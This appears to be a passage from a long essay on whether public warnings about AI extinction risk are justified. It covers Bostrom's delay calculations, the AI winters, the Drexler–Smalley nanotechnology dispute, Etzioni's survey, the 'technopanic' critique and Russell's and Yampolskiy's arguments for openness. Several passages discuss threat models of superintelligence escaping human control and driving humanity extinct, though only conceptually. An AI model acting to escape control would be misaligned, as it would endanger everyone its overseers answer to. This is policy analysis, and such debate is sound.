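More's claim that delay causes deaths is the strongest part of the transhumanist case. If AGI would prevent every death, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by a little over 0.7 percentage points to save as many people now alive, in expectation, as would die during that year. Each assumption behind that figure is open to question.

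If AGI prevented only half of all deaths, the break-even point would fall to under 0.4 percentage points. A slow rollout would make little difference. If new cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would push the whole process back by a year, so the total loss would still be about one year's preventable deaths. Progress in ordinary medicine matters more, because the delay would not cause any deaths that doctors had learned to prevent without AGI.

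The calculation also treats all deaths alike. Most people who die in a given year are old. If they would otherwise have lived another ten years on average, while the average person would lose forty years to extinction, the break-even point drops to about 0.2 percentage points. The original figure holds only if superintelligence would cure ageing as well as disease, so that an 85-year-old who just misses it loses centuries of life. Transhumanists do expect that, but it is a much stronger claim than that AI will improve medicine.

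Other dangers raise the figure, because delaying superintelligence also delays any protection it might provide against engineered plagues or nuclear war. If those dangers carry a 0.2% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.9 percentage points.

Finally, a delay has to be used to reduce the risk. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers a 5% risk by half a percentage point, which is too little to justify the delay, and a 20% risk by two points, which is more than enough.

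Bostrom works this out more formally in his 2026 paper. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those numbers, launching raises life expectancy if the chance of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. He then assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year and calculates how long people should wait. Some of his results are below.

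| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses a constant rate of one death in 40, or 2.5%, each year, which matches 40 years of remaining life. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are young and will not die for decades. The model's death rate for the first years of waiting is therefore more than three times too high.

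With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal delay before launch of eight months. With the actual death rate, it gives about eleven years. That is a little too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the right answer is much closer to eleven years than to eight months. With an initial risk of 5%, launching at once is optimal whichever death rate is used.

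Delay does harm, and that may well be a decisive argument against it for anyone who thinks the danger is small or that safety research is making no progress. It gives much less support to Goertzel's objection that extinction is possible but not likely, because a 20% danger isn't likely either and can still justify waiting years.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

All of these calculations leave out future generations. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, included them and estimated a far larger loss from delay than More did. With very advanced technology, a vast population could live happily across the reachable universe, and every year of delay means some of those lives never happen. Yet Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should try to maximise safety rather than speed.

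As a simplified example, suppose civilisation will last a billion years if it survives. A year's delay then loses roughly a billionth of the future, while extinction loses all of it. It is therefore worth waiting a year to lower the risk of extinction by one part in a billion, or ten million years to lower it by one percentage point. If only people now alive count, each year of delay must lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to break even, which is about seven million times as much. Two people could therefore agree on every prediction about AI and still disagree about delay because only one of them counts people not yet born.

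Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls Bostrom's new paper "a striking evolution in his thinking". That is true of its emphasis, but Bostrom had already argued in 2002 for developing superintelligence early. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and was surprised by how easily this happened. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if such people run the laboratories.

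Critics attacked Bostrom's decision to count only the wellbeing of people alive today. In an online discussion of his paper, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view all things considered, and that he was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies.

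Häggström found that defence too convenient and thought Bostrom should take responsibility for which question he chose to answer first. He doubted that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. He believed nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects them to learn most about safety once they have the real system to study, so a pause then, typically of months or a few years, would improve safety more than the same pause now. This assumes that the developers can keep the system under control while they study it, which Yudkowsky doubts.

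Bostrom has also come to worry about excessive fear. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on one of his interviews, reports him as saying that never building AGI would be tragic and that this was now possible, though unlikely. He regretted focusing only on the risks.

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists ways in which campaigns for a pause could go wrong. If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, they may not listen to the next one. AI companies may unite against their critics and push safety researchers aside. Some campaigners may turn violent. A temporary pause may become a permanent ban. He thinks this is more likely if the pause results from a popular movement that "stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence" than if officials introduce it for practical reasons. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and he accepts that even a failed campaign might bring more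 money for safety research. But a permanent ban could count as an existential disaster by his 2002 definition.

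## The fear that warnings would cost AI research its funding and good name

Goertzel and More feared losing the future that superintelligence might bring. AI researchers with no interest in transhumanism had the more ordinary worry that talk of killer machines would cost them their grants and make their field look ridiculous. This worry was understandable, because the field had already lost its funding and reputation once, and many of them had lived through it.

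### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding for and interest in AI research collapse. Researchers were using the phrase in 1984, while the field was still well funded. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces a panel discussion from the 1984 meeting of the field's American association. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened it by describing "deep unease" among people who had worked in AI for more than a few years. In his worst case, which he thought unlikely, the US military's driverless vehicles would fail, Japan would drop its national computing project, every AI start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to avoid mentioning AI.

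In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how the AI boom of the 1980s collapsed, with much of the damage done within a few years. The boom rested on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying hundreds of hand-written rules. The computer maker DEC boasted that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. But the rules needed constant upkeep, which occupied 59 technical staff at DEC by 1989, and few other companies could afford that. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave up on its driverless vehicle. The slump lasted about two decades, and people who kept working on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, called their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" rather than AI.

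In Haigh's account, the customers and agencies that stopped paying for AI did so because it had not done what its sellers promised, not because they feared intelligent machines. Fear had brought money in when Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government invested heavily. His campaign was hugely successful. A frightening message about a technology can increase its funding if people fear that a rival will get it first.

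Popular histories often describe an earlier AI winter, from 1974 to 1980. Haigh denies this happened in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a damning report from the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, but it did so to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh. In the same year, the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work with no direct military use. Yet the main AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978.

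The American law is a better precedent for the researchers' fears than either winter. Congress passed it because the Vietnam War had made people uneasy about the military's power over universities, which shows that politicians can restrict research money in response to a public worry. AI was also unusually vulnerable to cuts because it depended on a few laboratories, very expensive computers and a handful of funders, and had little to sell.

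The 1984 panellists disagreed about whether public opinion mattered. Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He thought the opinion of big business counted, because the presidents of disappointed companies would complain directly to senior people at the Defense Department. Mitch Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, had just spent several days discussing AI with members of the public, and had found exaggerated fears alongside the exaggerated hopes. People were afraid of losing their jobs, their privacy and control over their lives. Waldrop told the researchers that there was no point in dismissing such fears as neurotic and urged them to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue".

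Researchers cited the AI winters, which came from broken promises, against people who gave warnings. A warning that AI will soon outthink everyone is, like a promise, a claim about how powerful AI will become. In 2013 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Scott Alexander quotes the remark in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). Haigh would count only one real winter, but LeCun's concern is reasonable. Funders who have heard for years that superintelligence is coming may feel cheated if it doesn't arrive, whether they heard it as a promise or a warning.

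Warnings could therefore cost AI its funding either by frightening funders or by raising expectations that the technology then fails to meet. The AI winters are evidence only of the second, but they do explain why careful researchers minded what others said about their field. Ted Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial hopes drive the booms, but the busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment.

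### Grey goo

Nanotechnology is a closer precedent, because the man who had done most to popularise the field also warned that it could cause a catastrophe. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny devices that would hold molecules in exactly the right place to react and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He also described how self-copying machines might escape control and consume the living world, a disaster that became known as "grey goo". Drexler was then affiliated with MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and he named both replicating assemblers and thinking machines as threats to life on Earth.

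Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between them. According to Baum, Smalley believed that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for the field. He also believed assemblers were impossible. His first argument was that a device would need "fingers" to control each atom in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go.

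Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, since they would push whole molecules together and let them react by ordinary chemistry. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together mostly produces the wrong reaction. He argued that precise control needs something like an enzyme, that known enzymes work only in water, and that a machine that worked only in water could never make steel or silicon. In his last letter, Smalley described a recent talk to about 700 school students and accused Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children".

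Smalley was making the false-alarm objection, and he pressed it partly out of concern for the field's support. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley tried to dismiss the dangers because he feared for government funding. That is an opponent's view of his motives, and Smalley explained his technical reasons at some length. Drexler had a stake too, because he wanted the United States to fund a coordinated engineering programme to build what he had described.

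Drexler also denied that his warnings were an argument for stopping research. He had always held that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and he predicted that calming people with false claims of impossibility would fail and expose scientists to a "destructive backlash". Smalley, one of the field's most eminent scientists, provided the most interesting evidence on Drexler's side. He wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology, and that book included a chapter called "Engines of Destruction".

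Drexler's programme then lost its best chance of official support. The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law in late 2003. According to a 2004 account in The New Atlantis, a journal that sided with Drexler, one version of the bill ordered a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", his name for his programme, was technically sound, with a timeline and research agenda if possible. The final version instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", which scientists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted to a reporter that the Alliance had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the molecular manufacturing study removed.

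It is hard to say how much of this was due to fear. Companies that sold sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers had good reason to avoid any association with the end of the world. But the Alliance's president mocked Drexler's supporters as fantasists, which suggests that he thought their science was nonsense or wanted others to think so. The New Atlantis argued that anyone so sure the science was nonsense should have welcomed a study that would prove it. That is a fair point, though a trade group might also think that an official study gives a bad idea undeserved credibility. Even if nobody had been frightened of assemblers, technical doubt would probably have kept them out of the main programme, since Smalley thought they were impossible and would have opposed funding them.

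Nanotechnology as a whole did very well. The same act put federal spending on course to pass $1 billion a year by 2008. Congress approved it three years after Joy's essay in *Wired* and a year after *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about murderous nanomachines, while some critics were calling for a complete moratorium. The scare did not cost the field its funding, but the people most closely associated with the warning lost out. An AI researcher could conclude from this either that such warnings are harmless to a field or that nanotechnologists kept their funding by disowning Drexler.

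### The 2009 panel and its "overall comfort"

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the panel's 25 members, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who later became two of the best-known sceptics about AI risk. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of modifying genes.

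Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, limited the comparison with the biologists. The biologists' field was moving fast, and they had met during a moratorium on their research, but AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining the "overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and turning attention to nearer problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI.

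Horvitz and Selman raised a mild form of the false-alarm objection. They wrote that predictions of utopia and of catastrophe both frighten people because both involve radical change, but they did not claim that anyone had lost funding. Their evidence of growing public concern was a book and a forthcoming film about the Singularity. The panellists were judging their own field at the request of its association, so the public had reason to want a second opinion.

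The panel wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems would do, and some members wanted work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate how likely one was. So it was not recommending silence. People can consistently think something is unlikely and still want to study it, but the panel proposed to reassure the public about a danger while some of its members were asking for research to show how large that danger was.

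Not every member of the panel was comfortable. David McAllester, who according to Alexander chaired its group on long-term control, has called machines that redesign themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Horvitz told NPR that the stakes were high enough to justify some work even if the chance was small. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said he was finding that senior people who had never voiced concern in public privately thought the field had to take the issue very seriously. If they were typical, the field was less confident than it appeared to outsiders.

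### Sceptics and worriers who wanted the same thing

By 2015 journalists were contrasting worried celebrities such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking with AI researchers, whom they presented as sensible and better informed. On his blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander examined what the sceptics in these articles were saying. They kept making two points, that nobody was close to human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic. Alexander agreed with both, and so did the leaders of the AI risk movement. In a survey Bostrom helped run, the average researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and Bostrom and Muehlhauser expected it later than that.

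The sceptics and the people who were worried also made much the same recommendation, that a few bright people should start on the problem and nobody should panic or ban anything. LeCun, perhaps the most vocal sceptic, accepted that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for precautions, guidelines and ethics panels like those biologists set up in the 1970s.

If Alexander was right, the quarrel was largely about tone and urgency. He thought researchers were trying to start work early on a distant threat without creating so much hype that it "starts a giant backlash". The main disagreement he found was over whether people could deal with the problem when it arose, or AI might improve itself too quickly for that.

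His evidence was a collection of quotations. He chose the worried researchers because they had made strong statements, and his case that the sceptics agreed with them rests mainly on LeCun and Horvitz. The agreement also depended on nobody important asking for a ban. In 2015, researchers who feared for the field's freedom could be reassured that the people giving the warnings did not want one. MIRI now wants an international halt to work towards smarter-than-human AI, so not everyone who gives a warning can still offer that reassurance.

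### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the most direct economic case against warnings. It gave an annual Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, for the worst idea or policy against technology. In January 2016 the award went to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, a loose group that included Musk and Hawking, after they won 27% of a public vote among ten nominees. The other nominees included campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that had outlawed red-light cameras.

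ITIF argued that warnings distract people from AI's benefits and that needless panic could discourage public and private investment. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and was likely to erode support for research, development and adoption. ITIF was objecting to false alarms, since it called the doomsday scenarios science fiction and did not argue for hiding a real danger.

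ITIF's announcement offered no evidence that warnings had harmed AI research. ITIF wrote only that panic "could" do harm or was "likely" to, and named no cancelled grant or cautious investor. Atkinson also gave a counterexample when he remarked that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research. Musk, the most famous person giving the warning, had helped to found OpenAI the month before, and he was putting money into the field partly because he was worried.

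*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a February 2016 rebuttal in ACM Ubiquity, said that a handful of technology companies provided most of ITIF's funding. Its writer suspected that the think tank was trying to please them by mocking their political opponents. If so, ITIF had a reason to exaggerate the harm, although it might have held the same view without the money.

The rebuttal's better argument was historical. Between 1975 and 1988, Senator William Proxmire gave monthly "Golden Fleece" awards for wasteful public spending, often to government-supported research. Ed Catmull, co-founder of Pixar, thought the fear of public humiliation had discouraged researchers from taking risks. ITIF was trying to protect innovation by ridiculing scientists, a method that critics had long said harmed innovation. The writer accepted that some technological scares are bogus, but thought the honest response to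 a mistaken worry was to point out the mistake. The writer also noted that ITIF's awards had attracted little attention, so they probably hadn't done much harm either.

### Etzioni and the experts

In September 2016 Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He based it on a survey of AAAI fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of 193 fellows answered a single question about when we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% said never.

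Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he concluded that 92.5% of the fellows were not worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he had never asked the fellows whether they were worried. Russell was himself a fellow who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. They argued that the same results would have supported a headline saying that three-quarters of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, and that nobody would ignore a catastrophic climate risk merely because it was more than 25 years away.

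In Bostrom's own survey, which asked about consequences, more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" (an existential catastrophe). This is stronger evidence against Etzioni's headline than his survey is for it. But "on balance bad" includes many outcomes milder than extinction, so the result doesn't show that half of them expected a substantial chance of everybody dying.

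Etzioni also complained, as More later would, that doom-and-gloom predictions often overlook AI's potential benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell thought this was nonsense, arguing that engineers who study nuclear meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity, and that those benefits are no reason to stop mentioning meltdowns. They could have added that meltdowns also do great damage to the nuclear industry.

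Both sides had a stake in the argument. Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had formed in 2014. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, the institute's purposes included countering the message that AI could threaten humanity. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed in Oxford.

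Etzioni also published a comment from one of the fellows he surveyed that called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and the "Donald Trump" of AI, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeated it. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for quoting the comment, and Bostrom accepted the apology. As with Drexler, the reputation that suffered was that of the person who gave the warning.

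The two sides did not disagree much in substance. Etzioni had told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a timescale of 50 or 100 years. In his response to Dafoe and Russell, he agreed that scientists should use data to assess the risk, and said that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He objected that the warnings raised a false alarm about how soon the danger would come, and he worried about how the public would interpret them.

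### "Keep it quiet"

Smalley, ITIF and Etzioni all said publicly that the danger was unreal, exaggerated or remote. The objection that people should keep quiet about the danger rarely appears in print under its supporters' names, because people who want less discussion of a subject are unlikely to write essays about it. Most of what outsiders know about this objection comes from people who reject it.

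In the most specific example, Yampolskiy reports that some senior researchers contacted the people who had written a paper on malevolent AI, meaning AI designed to do harm. They were concerned about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research. He regards malevolent AI as the hardest kind of risk to deny, since no safety technique helps if the builder wants a dangerous machine. If he is right about why the researchers objected, the paper troubled them because it was convincing.

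Yampolskiy's account is thin evidence that researchers wanted to keep warnings quiet to protect AI's funding and reputation. He does not name or quote them, and he reports no funder who withdrew after reading the paper. The researchers may also have had a more respectable worry, that a guide to building malevolent AI could help somebody build it.

Elsewhere in the survey, Yampolskiy lists "Keep it Quiet" among the objections he attributes to bias. Its supporters fear another AI winter and want to avoid public discussion of both what advanced AI could do and its risks. That would stop boasts as well as warnings, which makes the appeal to AI winters more understandable, but it would also mean asking researchers to stop telling their funders what they hope to achieve. He quotes Russell describing a similar reaction in technical audiences, where some people accept that the problems are real but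 think it best not to mention them.

Yampolskiy's main reply is that AI researchers have a conflict of interest, because their careers, reputations, funding and share options may all depend on nobody obstructing AI. He says any ethics panel would flag this conflict. He cites the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and compares the AI industry with oil companies that rejected public concern about the climate even though they knew it was justified.

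This is a good reason not to let AI developers decide alone how dangerous AI is, but it does not show that they are wrong. It also applies to researchers who study AI risk for a living, Yampolskiy included, who would lose grants and influence if everyone came to believe the risk was negligible. Their incentives were weaker when the subject brought ridicule and little money. His list of objections for future study includes the excuse that important AI researchers might get angry and retaliate, which suggests that speaking up was also risky.

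Yampolskiy is less convincing on why developers need not fear the consequences of admitting a risk. He puts the burden on them to prove that their AI will be safe whatever its abilities and whoever uses it. He compares this with proving that a pit bull is safe around everyone, and concludes that we can at best show some chance of safe behaviour. A regulator who took the demand for proof literally could never approve anything, so his argument would support a researcher's fear of a permanent ban.

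Yampolskiy also proposed a small correction to the AAAI panel's advice. He agreed that scientists should explain themselves to the public, but wanted them to explain their "position" rather than their "comfort". The change matters because scientists can honestly report whatever position they hold, whereas the panel had decided in advance that the message should be reassuring.

### "Technopanic"

By 2024 investors were investing heavily in AI, and critics of the warnings worried more about laws than about grants. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley argue in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024) that describing AI in extremely negative terms can lead policymakers to adopt strict rules that "could chill or cancel beneficial innovation".

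They date the panic from June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said one of the company's language models was sentient. In February 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Open letters about existential risk followed that spring, and in June *Time* magazine promoted a cover story on AI with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". They argue that news outlets were competing to print the most outlandish claim. This is decent evidence that extinction warnings had reached a mass audience, but it doesn't show what the audience did about them.

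They write that claims of extinction are "likely having distorting effects" on public understanding, research funding, companies' priorities and regulation, citing an opinion essay in *Noema* magazine. Even if they are right, distorting research funding is different from reducing it. Money might move from one kind of AI research to another, which would hurt some laboratories and help others.

The three writers' interests were more political than financial. Adam Thierer worked at the R Street Institute and Taylor Barkley at the Abundance Institute, both of which favour light regulation of new technology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher who studies technology journalism. They grant that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics are level-headed. Theirs is a false-alarm objection, aimed at "fear appeals" and "threat inflation". They ask for calmer discussion rather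 than silence.

Their key term, "technopanic", makes that objection harder to assess. Critics use it for a fear they consider out of proportion to the danger, but the definition the three quote, from a 2013 article by Thierer, covers any "intense public, political, and academic responses" to a technology, including a response to a real emergency. The warning signs they list have the same weakness. These are apocalyptic language, references to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping government control. They may well be common in foolish articles, but someone who had correctly discovered a threat to all human life would also talk about the end of the world and want governments to act.

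Some of their examples do show how a warning might harm AI research. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and the writer Michael Cuenco called for an indefinite ban on AI, with permanent prohibitions across many industries. Anyone who thinks the danger is small has good reason to be alarmed by these proposals. But the list also includes the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote that a superintelligence would probably drive humanity extinct by being competent and having the wrong goals, without being evil or conscious. Bostrom made the same argument in 2002 with his example of a machine solving a mathematical problem, and calling the argument a panic does not answer it.

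## The case for speaking openly about the risk

Stuart Russell rejected the view of some people in technical audiences that it was "best not to mention" the problems of advanced AI. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that Yampolskiy quotes, he grouped this view with two other excuses for not trying to solve the problems, which were that nobody could solve them and that other things mattered more than the end of civilisation. He thought the issue was important enough to deserve "a public debate of the highest quality".

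The importance of a debate isn't enough reason to hold it in public, since governments discuss some very grave dangers in secret. But Russell and others have also given more specific arguments for openness.

### Safety as a transhumanist aim

Transhumanist goals such as living for a thousand years or copying a mind into a computer are impossible if AI kills everyone first. Technoprogressives, transhumanists who want to manage technology's risks and share its benefits widely, therefore treat identifying the risks as a step towards the future they want. Russell made the same point about AI in general in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), writing that if people fail to deal with the risks, "there will be no benefits".

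Goertzel and More would accept that extinction ends every transhumanist hope, but would add that people who die during a delay lose those hopes too. The argument's weak step is from safety to publicity, because a laboratory director could put safety first without ever mentioning the danger publicly.

Russell's reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker partly answers this. Pinker had argued that calling attention to AI's risks was inappropriate because the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would eliminate the serious ones. Russell answered that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. The culture would no longer exist if everyone trusted it and stopped pointing out risks.

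Still, engineers can tell one another about failures without telling the newspapers. The case for also telling the public depends on whether researchers will act without outside pressure and whether the remedy needs governments. Yudkowsky and Soares think the remedy does need governments, since they want an international ban.

### Warning before the danger is certain

Russell says that if astronomers detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody could know how long it would take to build. The right time to worry depends on how long the solution takes as well as when the danger arrives.

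Yampolskiy adds that designing a safe AI is harder than designing an AI, so it will always take longer. He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who warned that by the time people have eliminated the uncertainty "it could be too late". If they are right, anyone who waits for certainty before speaking will speak when it is too late to act.

The argument is harder to make for AI than for an asteroid, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit. AI risk is more like the many other disasters that people have predicted on uncertain evidence. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Alexander, 2025) lists several, including falling sperm counts, dying insects and collapsing birth rates. Any of them would change everything if true, and it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a given one is false. Most people shrug and wait for firmer evidence.

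Alexander thinks this habit has prevented a great deal of harm. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and a serious worldwide response would have been far worse. But the same habit failed in early 2020, when news outlets kept calling a coronavirus pandemic "speculative" after the virus had clearly escaped containment in China. He offers no rule for telling the two cases apart. He judges that AI deserves more concern than sperm counts, partly because people may get no chance to react once a superintelligence exists.

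Publishing the odds is one way to warn early without overstating the case. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* includes a complaint about journalists who wrote in early 2020 that the coronavirus probably wouldn't be a disaster. The complaint is that if they put the risk at 10%, that figure should have been the headline. This seems right, but publishing the odds would not have stopped the sterilisations, because governments can overreact to an honest estimate as well as to an exaggerated one.

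### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy demands that developers prove their systems safe, as the makers of other products must. If critics instead had to prove that AI was dangerous before speaking, they might have to wait until somebody had built the dangerous machine. Russell likewise complains that sceptics have never explained why superintelligent machines would necessarily stay under human control.

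The obvious objection is that nobody could meet such a demand. *Resources for Chapter 12*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents this as a reader's question: if nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, "Mustn’t we take some risk?" Some of Yampolskiy's practical suggestions are milder than his principle. They include a regulator for algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, a government "Safe AI Inside" certificate for products, and perhaps a temporary moratorium on AGI research but not on other AI research.

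Medicines regulators require manufacturers to test a drug in trials, then weigh its benefits against its risks. Manufacturers can meet this burden because they don't have to prove that the drug can never hurt anyone. Developers could meet a similar burden for most AI systems. The comparison fails for superintelligence, because the harm from a failed test might not be limited to a small number of people, as it is in a drug trial.

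Yampolskiy also appeals to a version of the precautionary principle that calls for measures against serious or irreversible harm even when the harm is unlikely. Taken literally, the principle forbids stopping AI as well as building it, since people will die without whatever cures AI would have found.

If developers bear the burden of proof, a critic can ask how they know that a system is safe, but a critic who says the system will kill everyone is making a prediction that needs its own evidence. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The companies haven't answered those questions either, which is a good reason for them to hold back.

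### The public's right to know

If AI caused human extinction, it would kill billions of people who had never worked on it, invested in it or agreed to the risk. Before operating, a surgeon has to tell the patient what might go wrong, and the patient can refuse. Häggström demands that a solid majority of the world's population consent to superintelligence, and this demand makes sense only if that majority has heard about the danger.

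A right to know is a right to accurate information, so it counts against useful exaggeration as well as silence. Alexander worried about exaggeration in *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020). He admired how normal Russell had made the danger sound by building up to it from present-day problems such as deepfakes and biased algorithms. But Alexander thought the press had greatly exaggerated some of these problems. He imagined people in 2040 asking why they should believe AI scientists about the Singularity when the same scientists had been wrong about deepfakes. He then half-dismissed the worry, joking that society never punishes anyone for being wrong.

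Zack M. Davis, the first reader to comment, gave in reply a reason for honesty besides trust. If speakers report the evidence that actually convinced them, listeners can combine it with everything else they know and decide for themselves.

If one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 95%, most listeners can't tell who is right. But they can learn that the experts disagree, which is useful to anyone deciding how much caution to demand. People can also discuss a danger openly without publishing instructions for causing it. And if the public has a right to hear about the risk of building superintelligence, it also has a right to hear More's argument about the harm of delay.

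Supporters of silence have a particular difficulty here, because they can't defend their policy to the people it affects without ending it.

### Losing trust

The last argument is that a field loses more trust by hiding a danger than by admitting it. Drexler predicted a backlash against nanotechnologists who offered false reassurance, and Yampolskiy's comparison with the tobacco companies relies on the same idea.

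Russell uses the example of nuclear power, and blames the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima for greatly reducing its benefits. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and several other European countries have announced plans to do so. From 1991 to 2010, the world added net nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the annual rate of the years just before Chernobyl. On this account, safety failures damaged the industry, and people who warned of them in advance were acting in its interest.

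Critics of extinction warnings could cite the same history. The Three Mile Island accident had no detectable effect on the health of people nearby, but it frightened the public, and that fear did lasting harm to the American nuclear industry. Russell's figures don't show how much of the damage came from accidents and how much came from fear of them.

The tobacco companies are also an awkward example, because concealment made them a lot of money for decades. A director who expects to retire in ten years may reasonably bet that the truth will come out after that. So the argument appeals to the long-term interest of a whole field, which the people who decide what to say may not share. It also has little force in the worst case, where a laboratory hides a real danger and everyone dies, because nobody would be left to distrust the laboratory.

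### "I Don’t Want to Be Alarmist"

In the twelfth chapter of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss why people, including experts, play down catastrophic risks. Using Chernobyl and the *Titanic* as examples, they argue that when authority figures insist that a disaster can't happen, people have "difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun". Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, concentrated on this chapter in its review of the book because it was the one the programme felt qualified to judge.

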